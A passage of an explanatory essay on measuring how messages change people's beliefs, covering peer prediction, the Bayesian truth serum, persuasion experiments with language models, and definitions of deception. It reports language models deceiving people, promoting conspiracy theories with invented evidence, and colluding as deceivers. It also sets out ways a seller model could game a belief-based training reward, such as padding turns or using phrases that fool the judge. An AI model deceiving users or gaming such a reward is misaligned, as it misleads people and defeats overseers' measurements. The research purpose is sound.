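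A correction is possible if there are two states and we know the error rate, e, which has to be the same in both. Call the states A and B, and let g(A) and g(B) be the gains if each is true. We want a score h for each label whose average is the correct gain whichever state is true:

(1 − e) × h(A) + e × h(B) = g(A)

e × h(A) + (1 − e) × h(B) = g(B)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in h(B) cancel, and h(A) is multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Therefore

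h(A) = [(1 − e) × g(A) − e × g(B)] / (1 − 2e)

The score for a label is (1 − e) times the gain if the label is right, minus e times the gain if the other state is true, all divided by 1 − 2e. The average is correct, but the individual scores become extreme as e approaches 1/2. The table shows this for the buyer's move from 0.5 to 0.9. Its last column gives the number of signals needed to reduce the standard error due to labelling mistakes to 0.1 bits.

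| Error rate | Score if the label is "garage" | Score if the label is "no garage" | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.848 | −2.322 | – |
| 0.1 | +1.244 | −2.718 | 141 |
| 0.2 | +1.905 | −3.379 | 447 |
| 0.3 | +3.225 | −4.699 | 1,319 |
| 0.4 | +7.188 | −8.662 | 6,029 |
| 0.45 | +15.113 | −16.587 | 24,870 |
| 0.49 | +78.511 | −79.985 | about 628,000 |

At an error rate of 1/2 the labels carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

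Misjudging the error rate also distorts the score more when the rate is higher. Suppose there is a garage, so the correct score is 0.848. If the researcher assumes an error rate of 0.1 when it is really 0.05, the average score is 1.046, but if they assume 0.45 when it is really 0.4, the average is 2.433. The best way to estimate the rate is to have the expert label some cases where the truth is known. If the expert misses garages more often than they report nonexistent ones, the same derivation works with two rates. If a is the error rate when A is true and b is the rate when B is true, then h(A) = [(1 − b) × g(A) − a × g(B)] / (1 − a − b).

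Using the expert's reliability as the reference ignores what the seller's own behaviour shows about the house. This seemingly simpler method gives the garage a probability of 0.9 whenever a reliable expert reports one. Suppose a seller says "garage" only about houses that have none, so that every buyer loses 2.322 bits. If the expert has a 10% error rate, the simpler method gives an average loss of 1.751 bits, while the corrected score gives the actual average loss of 2.322 bits.

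A panel has a lower error rate than one expert. If three experts are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Using such a panel reduces the number of signals needed from 447 to about 149, though the total number of expert opinions stays the same.

Independence is often a bad assumption. If all three experts learned from the same flawed textbook, the panel is no better than one of them. The problem is worse if the sender has influenced the experts. A company that misleads the public may have misled the panel with the same studies, and the panel's labels will then be wrong on exactly the claims where the company lied. The correction would make the company look even more informative, because it scales up the credit for matching the panel.

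### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses the agreement between informants and requires no labels. When several people have observed the same thing and answer honestly, their answers can help predict one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Their method takes two models' answers to a question, the source's and the target's, and a third model that acts as a predictor. The predictor first estimates the probability of the target's answer without any help. It then reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again. The source's score is

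log₂ Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log₂ Pr(target's answer)

This is an accuracy gain in which the target's answer replaces the true state. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average score as the source.

Suppose two inspectors each examine a bridge that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, independently. If both report honestly, their answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor who knows this uses one inspector's answer to predict the other's. When the answers match, the predictor has raised the probability of the other's answer from 0.5 to 0.68, a gain of 0.444 bits. When they differ, it has lowered that probability to 0.32, a loss of 0.644 bits. Now suppose either inspector can report the opposite of what they concluded, while the predictor still assumes both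 are honest.

| First inspector | Second inspector | Chance that they match | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | +0.096 bits |
| Reverses | Honest | 0.32 | −0.296 bits |
| Honest | Reverses | 0.32 | −0.296 bits |
| Reverses | Reverses | 0.68 | +0.096 bits |

An inspector who expects the other to be honest does best to be honest too. More generally, Qiu and colleagues state that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. This result assumes that everyone involved starts with the same probabilities for each combination of answers. It also requires the predictor to report its estimates honestly, and a log score for its own predictions gives it an incentive to do so. They prove an approximate version for participants who start with different probabilities, provided there are many participants and predictors, all from the same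 population.

As the last row shows, two liars who reverse their answers score as well as two honest inspectors. If both inspectors ignore the bridge and repeat the same rumour, even a false one, their answers always match and they score 0.444 bits each time, more than four times the reward for honest inspection.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Having a judge model rate the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

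Small predictors often did better than large ones. According to Qiu and colleagues, a weak predictor cannot solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a false answer does more damage to its prediction. In one comparison, the correlation between a model's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. In another, an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. The researchers recommend testing several predictors on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

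The correlation between average scores and accuracy across sets of questions also varies by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This may be because models disagree more in their starting assumptions outside science and mathematics. It may also be because models trained on similar text share misconceptions. If so, an answer that repeats a popular myth helps to predict the other models' answers.

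Qiu and colleagues also tested groups with several deceivers. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller predictor, the honest models still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. These deceivers had not planned together, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist.

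### The Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It suits questions where the majority may be wrong, because a minority answer can score highest.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, 40% of local residents notice signs of damage, and if it is safe, 10% think they have noticed some. Residents who think they have noticed damage say "unsafe", and the rest say "safe". Everyone knows these percentages but not whether the bridge is safe.

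1. Residents who noticed damage have a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is unsafe, so they predict that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of residents will say "unsafe".
2. Residents who noticed nothing have a credence of 0.4 that it is unsafe, and predict 22%.
3. The bridge is in fact unsafe, and 40% say so. The serum averages the predictions by taking the mean of their logarithms, which gives 26.2% for "unsafe" and 73.0% for "safe".
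4. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Unsafe" earns log₂(0.40/0.262) = +0.611 bits, and "safe" earns log₂(0.60/0.730) = −0.282 bits.

The correct answer, "unsafe", wins even though 60% of residents disagreed with it. If the bridge had been safe, only 10% would have said "unsafe", which is fewer than predicted, so "safe" would have won. A separate reward for accurate predictions encourages people to take the second question seriously.

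Before the results are in, a resident can expect a higher score from answering honestly, as long as the others are honest. A resident who noticed damage can expect 0.249 bits from saying "unsafe" and −0.180 bits from saying "safe". A resident who noticed nothing can expect 0.026 bits from "safe" and −0.476 bits from "unsafe". This advantage for honesty is guaranteed only in a large group whose members start with the same probabilities and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

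The serum does not protect against errors that people share. If the bridge is safe but a false rumour has convinced 40% of residents that it is damaged, and people predict the same percentages as before, "unsafe" wins as it did above. A coordinated group can produce this pattern deliberately if its members all give the same false answer and predict that few people will give it.

Neither method produces a probability for the true state. A researcher can score a buyer's change of belief by treating the winning answer as a label that is sometimes wrong. The researcher can estimate how often winning answers are wrong on similar questions with known answers, then apply the correction from the previous section.

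### Questions without an accepted reference

On contested questions, people may disagree about which reference to score beliefs against. Ren and colleagues left subjective and widely debated claims out of their test. Researchers who study political messages cannot always exclude such claims, but they can report the score under several references.

Suppose readers have a credence of 0.5 that a new wage law will cause job losses. One leaflet would raise it to 0.8, and a milder one would raise it to 0.6. A ministry, an academic panel and a business federation have each published a probability of job losses.

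| Reference | Probability of job losses | Gain from the strong leaflet | Gain from the mild leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 0.3 | −0.722 bits | −0.146 bits |
| Academic panel | 0.6 | −0.122 bits | +0.029 bits |
| Business federation | 0.85 | +0.378 bits | +0.175 bits |

The break-even points are 0.66 for the strong leaflet and 0.55 for the mild one. Publishing them lets readers who reject all three references judge the leaflets by their own. Someone who puts the chance of job losses at 0.6 will conclude that the strong leaflet misled people and the mild one informed them slightly.

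The expected gain under a weighted average of several references is the same weighted average of their separate gains. If every reference gives a positive score, every weighted average does too, and the choice of reference doesn't affect the verdict. If the signs differ, the verdict depends on the reference, and a single average hides this. For example, weighting the three references equally gives the strong leaflet −0.155 bits, which looks like a mild case of misleading readers, even though the references disagree on whether it misleads them.

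The leaflet writers' own credences are still a useful reference. A campaigner with a credence of 0.9 in job losses and an opponent with a credence of 0.2 can both expect to inform readers, even though each thinks the other is misleading them. A campaigner who privately puts the chance at 0.4 and distributes the strong leaflet expects readers to lose 0.522 bits. Both sides can recognise this as misinformation in expectation, even if they disagree about the law.

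Some claims in such a leaflet, like "the law is unfair", may have no true state that everyone could accept, even in principle. A researcher can still score the factual beliefs that the leaflet changes, such as how many people would lose their jobs or who would get a raise. The researcher can also use the opinion of some group, such as citizens who have heard both sides, as the reference for fairness. The score then measures whether readers moved toward that group's opinion, and the researcher should report it as that, not as a gain in accuracy.

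## Measuring belief change in people and language-model dialogues

Every accuracy score is calculated from the receiver's credences, which researchers have to ask for or estimate. If the questions have known answers, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the questions before collecting any messages. Include some on which the sender argues for the truth and some on which the sender argues for a falsehood.
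2. Ask each receiver for the probability of each answer.
3. Send the signal to a random part of the sample. The rest form a control group, which spends the same time on something unrelated.
4. Ask for the probabilities again and score each receiver's change. The signal's effect is the average gain among those who received it, minus the average gain in the control group.

The control group is necessary because people change their answers even when nobody tells them anything. They think again, or give a milder answer the second time because their first was unusually extreme. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), one treated group's misinformation score fell by 0.341, and the matching control group's also fell, by 0.108. A before-and-after comparison of the treated group alone would have overstated the treatment's effect by nearly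 half.

The questions should cover true claims as well as false ones, because a message that makes people suspicious of everything makes their beliefs more accurate about fake headlines but less accurate about real ones.

Randomly assigning people to a conversation shows the effect of being in it, but not the effect of any particular remark. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chat. The two will draw out very different replies, but their views afterwards would probably differ even if the replies were the same. To measure the effect of a particular remark, researchers have to write it in advance and randomly assign who sees it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a trial with 903 people on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, had one group read a single message, another hold a dialogue and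 a third serve as the control. Its analysis adjusted the final ratings for each person's initial belief, which usually gives a more precise estimate than subtracting the initial rating from the final one.

### Common faults in stated credences

The wording of the question can change a score by one bit. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), one participant rated a genuine news item about elections in Kyrgyzstan "Fake 60", then changed this to "REAL 100" after an AI model explained the background. If 60 is the probability that the item is fake, the participant's credence that it was real rose from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 1.322 bits. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, that credence started at 0.2, and the gain was 2.322 bits. Asking "How probable is it that this item is real?" avoids the ambiguity.

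Answers such as "REAL 100" also risk an infinite log-loss. Besides setting a floor on credences, researchers can offer finer choices near the ends of the scale, such as "1 chance in 100" and "1 in 1,000".

People also tend to anchor on their first answer, out of habit or to seem consistent. Someone who first said 50% might move only to 65% after hearing an argument, but would have said 80% if not asked beforehand. Anchoring makes both good and bad influence look weaker. Researchers can check for it by skipping the first question for a random half of the sample. They can also skip it for everyone and use the control group's answers as the baseline, but then they can score only groups, not individuals.

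Finally, participants may guess what the experimenter wants and, after ten minutes of hearing that a theory is true, move the slider out of politeness. Paying for accuracy gives them a reason to answer sincerely if the payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule. For example, a person who gives the right answer a credence of q could win a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)². Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right then has a 79% chance of winning if they report 70%, and a 70% chance if they report 100%.

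### Persuading quiz takers of right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 Americans, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of them to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. For each question, they privately told the persuader whether to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won a £10 bonus.

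Some questions were ordinary trivia, and others paired the right answer with an invented one. One asked whether the "Incan" or the invented "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked writing. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise, and the researchers scored the answers two weeks later.

| Quiz takers | Persuader argued for | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
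| Alone | – | 70.2% | – |
| With Claude | Right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| With a human | Right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| With Claude | Wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| With a human | Wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

A second study with 559 people tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on a partly different set of questions. Quiz takers scored 8.3 points higher than people working alone when the model argued for right answers, and 17.5 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

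These results illustrate why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer, but people working alone already got 70% right, so most of that agreement would have happened without Claude's argument.

Claude seems to have done more harm with falsehoods than good with truths, but this depends on the questions. When nearly everyone already knows the answer, a persuader has little room to help and much room to mislead. After the researchers removed the 12 questions that over 90% of people had answered correctly alone, Claude's effects were +15.3 points when it argued for true answers and −10.9 points when it argued for false ones. The forecasting questions complicate the comparison further because the persuaders didn't know the answers. On those questions, a "truthful" persuader argued that the recent trend would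 continue, which was right for 14 of the 18.

Liu and colleagues did not ask for credences before the chats, so nobody can calculate each person's gain. They did ask how confident people were in their final answers, and the average was 66.5% among people working alone and 78.9% among those paired with Claude. Talking to Claude made people more confident, but it did not make them more accurate overall. If we count Claude's truthful and deceptive attempts equally, the people paired with it got about 69% of their answers right, slightly fewer than the people working alone.

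### Advice from models that are often wrong

The same pattern appears in a study that measured confidence before and after the conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. The researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation in one experiment, with 123 students, but not in another, with 128.

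| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Some of these students would have switched answers anyway. The study had no control group, so the researchers estimated this share from the students' initial confidence, taking 0% confidence to mean a 50% chance of switching and 100% to mean no chance. In the experiment with feedback, the estimate averaged 40%. Students switched more often than that even when the model had been wrong four times in a row.

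In that experiment, the share of correct answers to the fifth question barely changed, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after. But the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, which on the researchers' scale is a rise in credence in the chosen answer from 0.605 to 0.88. If we assume that every student had the average confidence, whether right or wrong, log-loss rose from 1.03 bits to 1.71 bits and the Brier penalty from 0.52 to 0.83. This calculation is rough, but it shows that counting correct answers can miss most of the damage.

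Without feedback, the students did not learn to distrust a bad adviser. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did learn a little, although nobody told them the answers until the end. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. Some questions were easy enough for people to recognize a false claim, and people trusted Claude less after it had argued against an answer they were sure of. Jones and colleagues also found that the model was more persuasive when its answer was true in the first conversation, which was about a question the student had felt sure of. Across both experiments, students who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false.

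### Conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a fall in belief nearly always made it more accurate.

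The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief started at 55 on average, rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The two effects are similar in points but less similar in bits. If the theory is false, someone who starts at the average loses 0.52 bits when the model promotes it and gains 0.34 bits when the model argues against it.

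Individual changes could be far larger. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after talking to an ordinary GPT-4o, a loss of 5.67 bits. After a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, the belief fell to 10, a gain of 6.49 bits.

The study had no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI model about something else. Arguing in both directions also partly makes up for the missing control group, since any general drift in the ratings would raise one effect and lower the other.

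The final study tested four newer models, with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, so counting false claims would have ranked them in the wrong order. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, which is consistent with the experiments on paltering.

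*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also measured persuasion and the accuracy of the AI's claims. Telling one model to fabricate information made its claims less accurate without clearly making it more persuasive. But a change in someone's political position cannot be scored for accuracy, so these results don't show whether the AI misled anyone.

Costello and colleagues' final study also checked whether people meant their ratings. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points. After a model promoted it, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 8.8 points. Yet for the three models that complied, belief ratings rose after promotion about as much as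 they fell after counterargument. People may be careful about what they post in public, but some of the stated increase in belief may have been politeness.

### Language models as listeners

Researchers can replace the human receiver with a language model, which costs less and avoids some of these faults. They can question one copy of the model before the message and a fresh copy after it, so the first answer can't anchor the second. They can also read the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" instead of asking it for a number. The main difficulty is making the model respond as a person would.

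Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,000 dialogues between language models in four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, and a charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2. In the fourth task, two players divide up books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. Each of the first three tasks has five facts that can be true or false, such as whether the house has a garage.

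In the formal model, the listener assumes that anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε and updates by Bayes' rule. If ε is 0.1, a buyer's credence that there is a garage rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the seller says there is one. The buyer infers nothing from what the seller leaves out.

In the experiments, however, a language model read each dialogue and guessed what the listener believed. The prompt asked for "a single integer", and all the published readings are 0 or 1. This measure would therefore probably miss a fall in credence from 0.95 to 0.55, but would count a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 as a complete change of mind. According to the paper's main text, a separate listener model made these guesses, but according to its appendix, the judge model made them, and the judge knows the facts. A judge that knows there is a garage may be too quick to conclude that the buyer believes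 there is one.

Let b₀ be the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first turn, bₜ the beliefs after turn t, φ the true facts and n the number of turns. The distance |x − y| adds up the absolute differences over all the facts. Deceptive regret, which rated the honest house seller as rather deceptive, and belief misalignment, which did not, are

deceptive regret = (1/n) × sum over turns t of |bₜ − bₜ₋₁|

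belief misalignment = (1/n) × (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|)

A listener who starts with one error and has three after four turns has a belief misalignment of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

Belief misalignment matched the 20 human raters more closely (0.788) than deceptive regret did (0.738). The share of utterances that a judge model called deceptive (0.672) and the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of utterances (0.584) matched less closely. With 60 dialogues, the margin of error around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. The human ratings measure how deceptive the dialogues seemed to readers, which may differ from how much they would have misled a buyer.

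Another result casts more doubt on the measurements. In the house task, the researchers told some sellers to lie and others to be honest. Five of the eight models had higher belief misalignment when told to be honest than when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models asked to be truthful may overcompensate with disclaimers. The readings of the buyers' beliefs may also be unreliable, and testing human buyers would be the best way to find out.

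### Absolute error and the missing zero point

Belief misalignment measures distance by absolute error, the same improper measure under which the exaggerating salesman got credit. If 70% of a seller's houses have a garage, a seller who raises buyers' credence that a given house has one from 0.7 to 1 lowers their expected error from 0.42 to 0.3.

Switching to squared error would not be enough, because it equals absolute error when every reading is 0 or 1. Yes-or-no readings round a credence of 0.7 up to 1, which is the same exaggeration that absolute error rewards. A proper version of the measure would need graded credences as well as a different penalty.

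The published scores are also hard to interpret because most have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the paper does not give the rule. Before rescaling, zero means no change and a negative score means that the listener moved toward the truth. The appendix on the formula shows only that the changes at each turn add up to the overall change. With five facts, the lowest and highest possible scores are −5/n and 5/n, and if the rescaling uses these, "no change" becomes 0.5. For the house task, scores before rescaling generally run from −1 to 0.5, according to the paper. If the rescaling uses that range, "no change" becomes about 0.67.

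The average for the house task is 0.42, so on either reading the buyers ended up closer to the truth. Only one of the eight models scored above 0.5 without special instructions, at 0.67. The paper nevertheless describes the models' scores as "non-trivial levels of deception". Its headline figure, that models deceive in 26% of turns, matches the average share of utterances that the judge model labeled deceptive, not a measure of the listener's beliefs. A positive rescaled score is not evidence that sellers misled anyone, though they may well have made many deceptive statements while leaving buyers better informed overall.

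An example about a customer buying a laptop adds to the confusion. The customer ends up wrong about three of the five features, and the paper gives a misalignment of 0.6. But the support agent speaks seven times, so the formula cannot give more than 3/7, or 0.43, before rescaling. The 0.6 is the share of features the customer has wrong at the end, and we can't tell from it how much the customer's beliefs changed unless we know what they were at the start.

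### Using the score as a training reward

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment to train Llama-3.1-8B as a seller by reinforcement learning. The table compares this seller with the untrained model, the standard version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues. The task reward measures how well the seller did at its task.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
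|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Trained to imitate filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to lower misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The paper describes the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but this percentage means little unless 0 stands for no deception, just as a fall from 20°C to 10°C does not halve the heat. If "no change" is 0.67, the instruction-trained seller was already informing buyers, and training roughly tripled the effect. The score of 0.11 fits a "no change" value of 0.67 better than one of 0.5. If the value were 0.5, a score of 0.11 would mean the seller corrected 3.9 of the buyer's errors on average. Buyers who start out wrong about half of the five features have only 2.5 errors to correct, so their average score could fall no lower than 0.25.

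With this improvement, the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice. Some of the lost reward may have come from sales that an honest seller ought to lose. But imitating filtered dialogues achieved much of the improvement with almost no loss of reward, so it may be the better method when the seller also needs to sell houses.

A model trained on this score learns to make a simulated buyer's measured beliefs match the facts, which it can do without being honest. It might find phrases, such as "so now you know there's a garage", that convince the program reading the dialogue but would not convince a person. If the simulated buyer assumes that sellers lie, the seller earns the best score by denying that there is a garage when there is one. The reward also covers only five features, so lies about the roof don't lower the score.

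Dividing by the number of turns creates another loophole. A seller who plants one false belief scores 0.5 in a two-turn conversation, but only 0.1 after padding it to ten turns. The seller might also memorize the answers. The appendix lists a single set of true features for the house, although one of its examples uses a different set. If the same house keeps coming up, a model can earn the reward by reciting its features instead of learning to report whatever it is told.

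Researchers could make these shortcuts less rewarding by training the seller with a mix of trusting and suspicious buyers, varying the house and the features buyers ask about, and using the Brier rule or log-loss to score the total change in buyers' graded beliefs. A separate penalty for false statements would discourage lies that happen to improve a buyer's beliefs.

They would also need a test that does not rely on the reward. The score of 0.11 comes from the same measure that the seller was trained to lower, so it cannot show whether the seller became more honest or just better at lowering the measure. Testing with a different listener model would be a partial check. A stronger check would be to have people talk to the trained seller, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, and compare how accurate their beliefs are with the beliefs of people who talked to the untrained seller or to nobody.

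## Deciding whether a misleading signal is deceptive

In November 1948, the *Chicago Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", although Truman had won the election. A reader whose credence in a Truman victory fell from 0.4 to 0.05 lost 3 bits, as much as if the editors had lied. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, treats the headline as an honest mistake, because the editors neither meant to mislead anyone nor benefited from doing so. Most researchers who define deception want to exclude such accidents, but they disagree about how.

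### Intent

According to the traditional philosophical analysis, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Foreseeing the false belief is not enough. The editors of the *Onion*, a satirical newspaper, know that a few readers will take its stories literally, and Iran's state news agency once reported an opinion poll invented by the *Onion* as real. Fallis at first counted misleading information as disinformation if its source foresaw that it would mislead, but later dropped this condition because of such cases.

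The same distinction applies to the car seller who says only "the engine is fine". A seller who chose those words because buyers would infer that the brakes work has deceived them. One who merely realises that some buyers will infer this is more like the *Onion*'s editors, at least at first. Fallis adds that people's mistake is no longer an accident if the source of the statement sees that it has misled them and has a chance to correct them but doesn't.

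Requiring intent would mean that most animals cannot deceive. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their prey, then steals it. Birch counts this as biological deception even if the drongo has no intentions about what meerkats believe. The requirement also excludes people who sincerely believe the conspiracy theories they spread, although some websites keep promoting these theories because they attract readers.

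Intent is hard to establish in machines too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other believes a false claim that the deceiver does not believe. The paper describes this as a test of observable behaviour, but applying it still requires inferring what the deceiver intends and believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intent and requires only that an AI system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system.

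*AI Deception*'s approach is useful for listing risks, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model's deceptive behaviour does not show why the model behaved that way. A model may repeat a misconception because its training made the false wording likely, rather than because the falsehood will mislead. If a fraudster uses a model to write a scam email, the intent to deceive is the fraudster's unless the model itself chose to mislead.

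One way to help tell deception from a mistake is to change the listener described in the prompt. If a model drops a false claim when the prompt says the listener can check it, the model probably made the claim partly because it misleads. If the model makes the claim to every listener, a learned mistake is more likely. The new prompt must not reveal the right answer, or the model may drop the claim because it has been corrected.

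### Benefit to the sender

Skyrms defines deception by benefit instead of intent. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it gives the sender a higher payoff, and the receiver a lower one, than if the receiver had known the true state. Fallis and Lewis agree that benefit to the sender can distinguish deception from accident, because it can explain why the signal persists. But they argue that Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with the wrong alternative.

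Their first example, Game 1, is the mating game introduced earlier. Each cell below gives the female's payoff, then the male's.

| Female | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial females send signal A 7/9 of the time and signal B 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have a signal of their own. When an amphibious female sends A, the male's credences that she is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). His credence in her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, a loss of 0.585 bits. He takes her to the beach, where she earns 10. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water and she would have earned 2.

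Fallis and Lewis do not need to choose a scoring rule to show that this signal misleads. The credences (7/9, 2/9, 0) are clearly worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), which give more to the truth and less to the main falsehood. Those are no better than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which give the truth the same credence and spread the rest more evenly. The females also earn 10, the most the game allows, whatever their type, while under full disclosure they would average 4.7. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the signal is deceptive.

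The amphibious female's payoff explains why she does not fully disclose her type, but not why she sends the misleading signal instead of the informative one. The male goes to the beach after either signal, so she would also earn 10 by sending B, which raises his credence in the truth to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that selection would not make the misleading signal more common. They reply that many of the game's equilibria contain misleading signals, but this does not show that those signals persist because they mislead.

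Game 2 has only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers.

| Female | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send A 3/4 of the time and never send B. Amphibious females send A and B 3/8 of the time each. Both types send C the remaining quarter of the time, so C carries no information. If an amphibious female sends A, the male's credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which again loses 0.585 bits. He chooses land, so she earns 4 and he earns nothing. If he had known her type, she would have earned nothing and he would have earned 10, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

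But she would have earned 12 by sending C. Her signals earn her 4.5 on average and A earns only 4, so selection would make A rarer among amphibious females. Across both types of female, this strategy earns 8.3 on average, compared with 6 for full disclosure and 12 for always sending the same signal. Females who used to disclose everything would have had a reason to adopt it, but those who used to reveal nothing would have adopted it by mistake. Fallis and Lewis therefore say that the signal is not necessarily deceptive.

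Skyrms's comparison can also miss deception. In Game 3, every female would earn 10 if the male knew her type, but the females have only two signals. Terrestrial females use one, and amphibious and aquatic females share the other. The male responds to the shared signal in the way that suits aquatic females, and an amphibious female who sends it earns only 2. She can earn 5 by imitating the terrestrial signal, so imitation spreads. When 2/7 of amphibious females imitate it, the signal again moves the male's credences to (7/9, 2/9, 0).

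| Misleading signal from an amphibious female | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | −0.585 bits | −0.585 bits | −0.585 bits |
| Her payoff | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Her payoff if the male knew her type | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Her best payoff from another available signal | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Game 3 is the clearest case of deception because it is the only game where the misleading signal gives the amphibious female a higher payoff than every available alternative. Skyrms's definition excludes it because she would do better still if the male knew the truth. The deception lasts only until more than half of amphibious females imitate the terrestrial signal. After that, the signal raises the male's credence in the truth above 1/3 and no longer misleads him.

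### Misleading as a function

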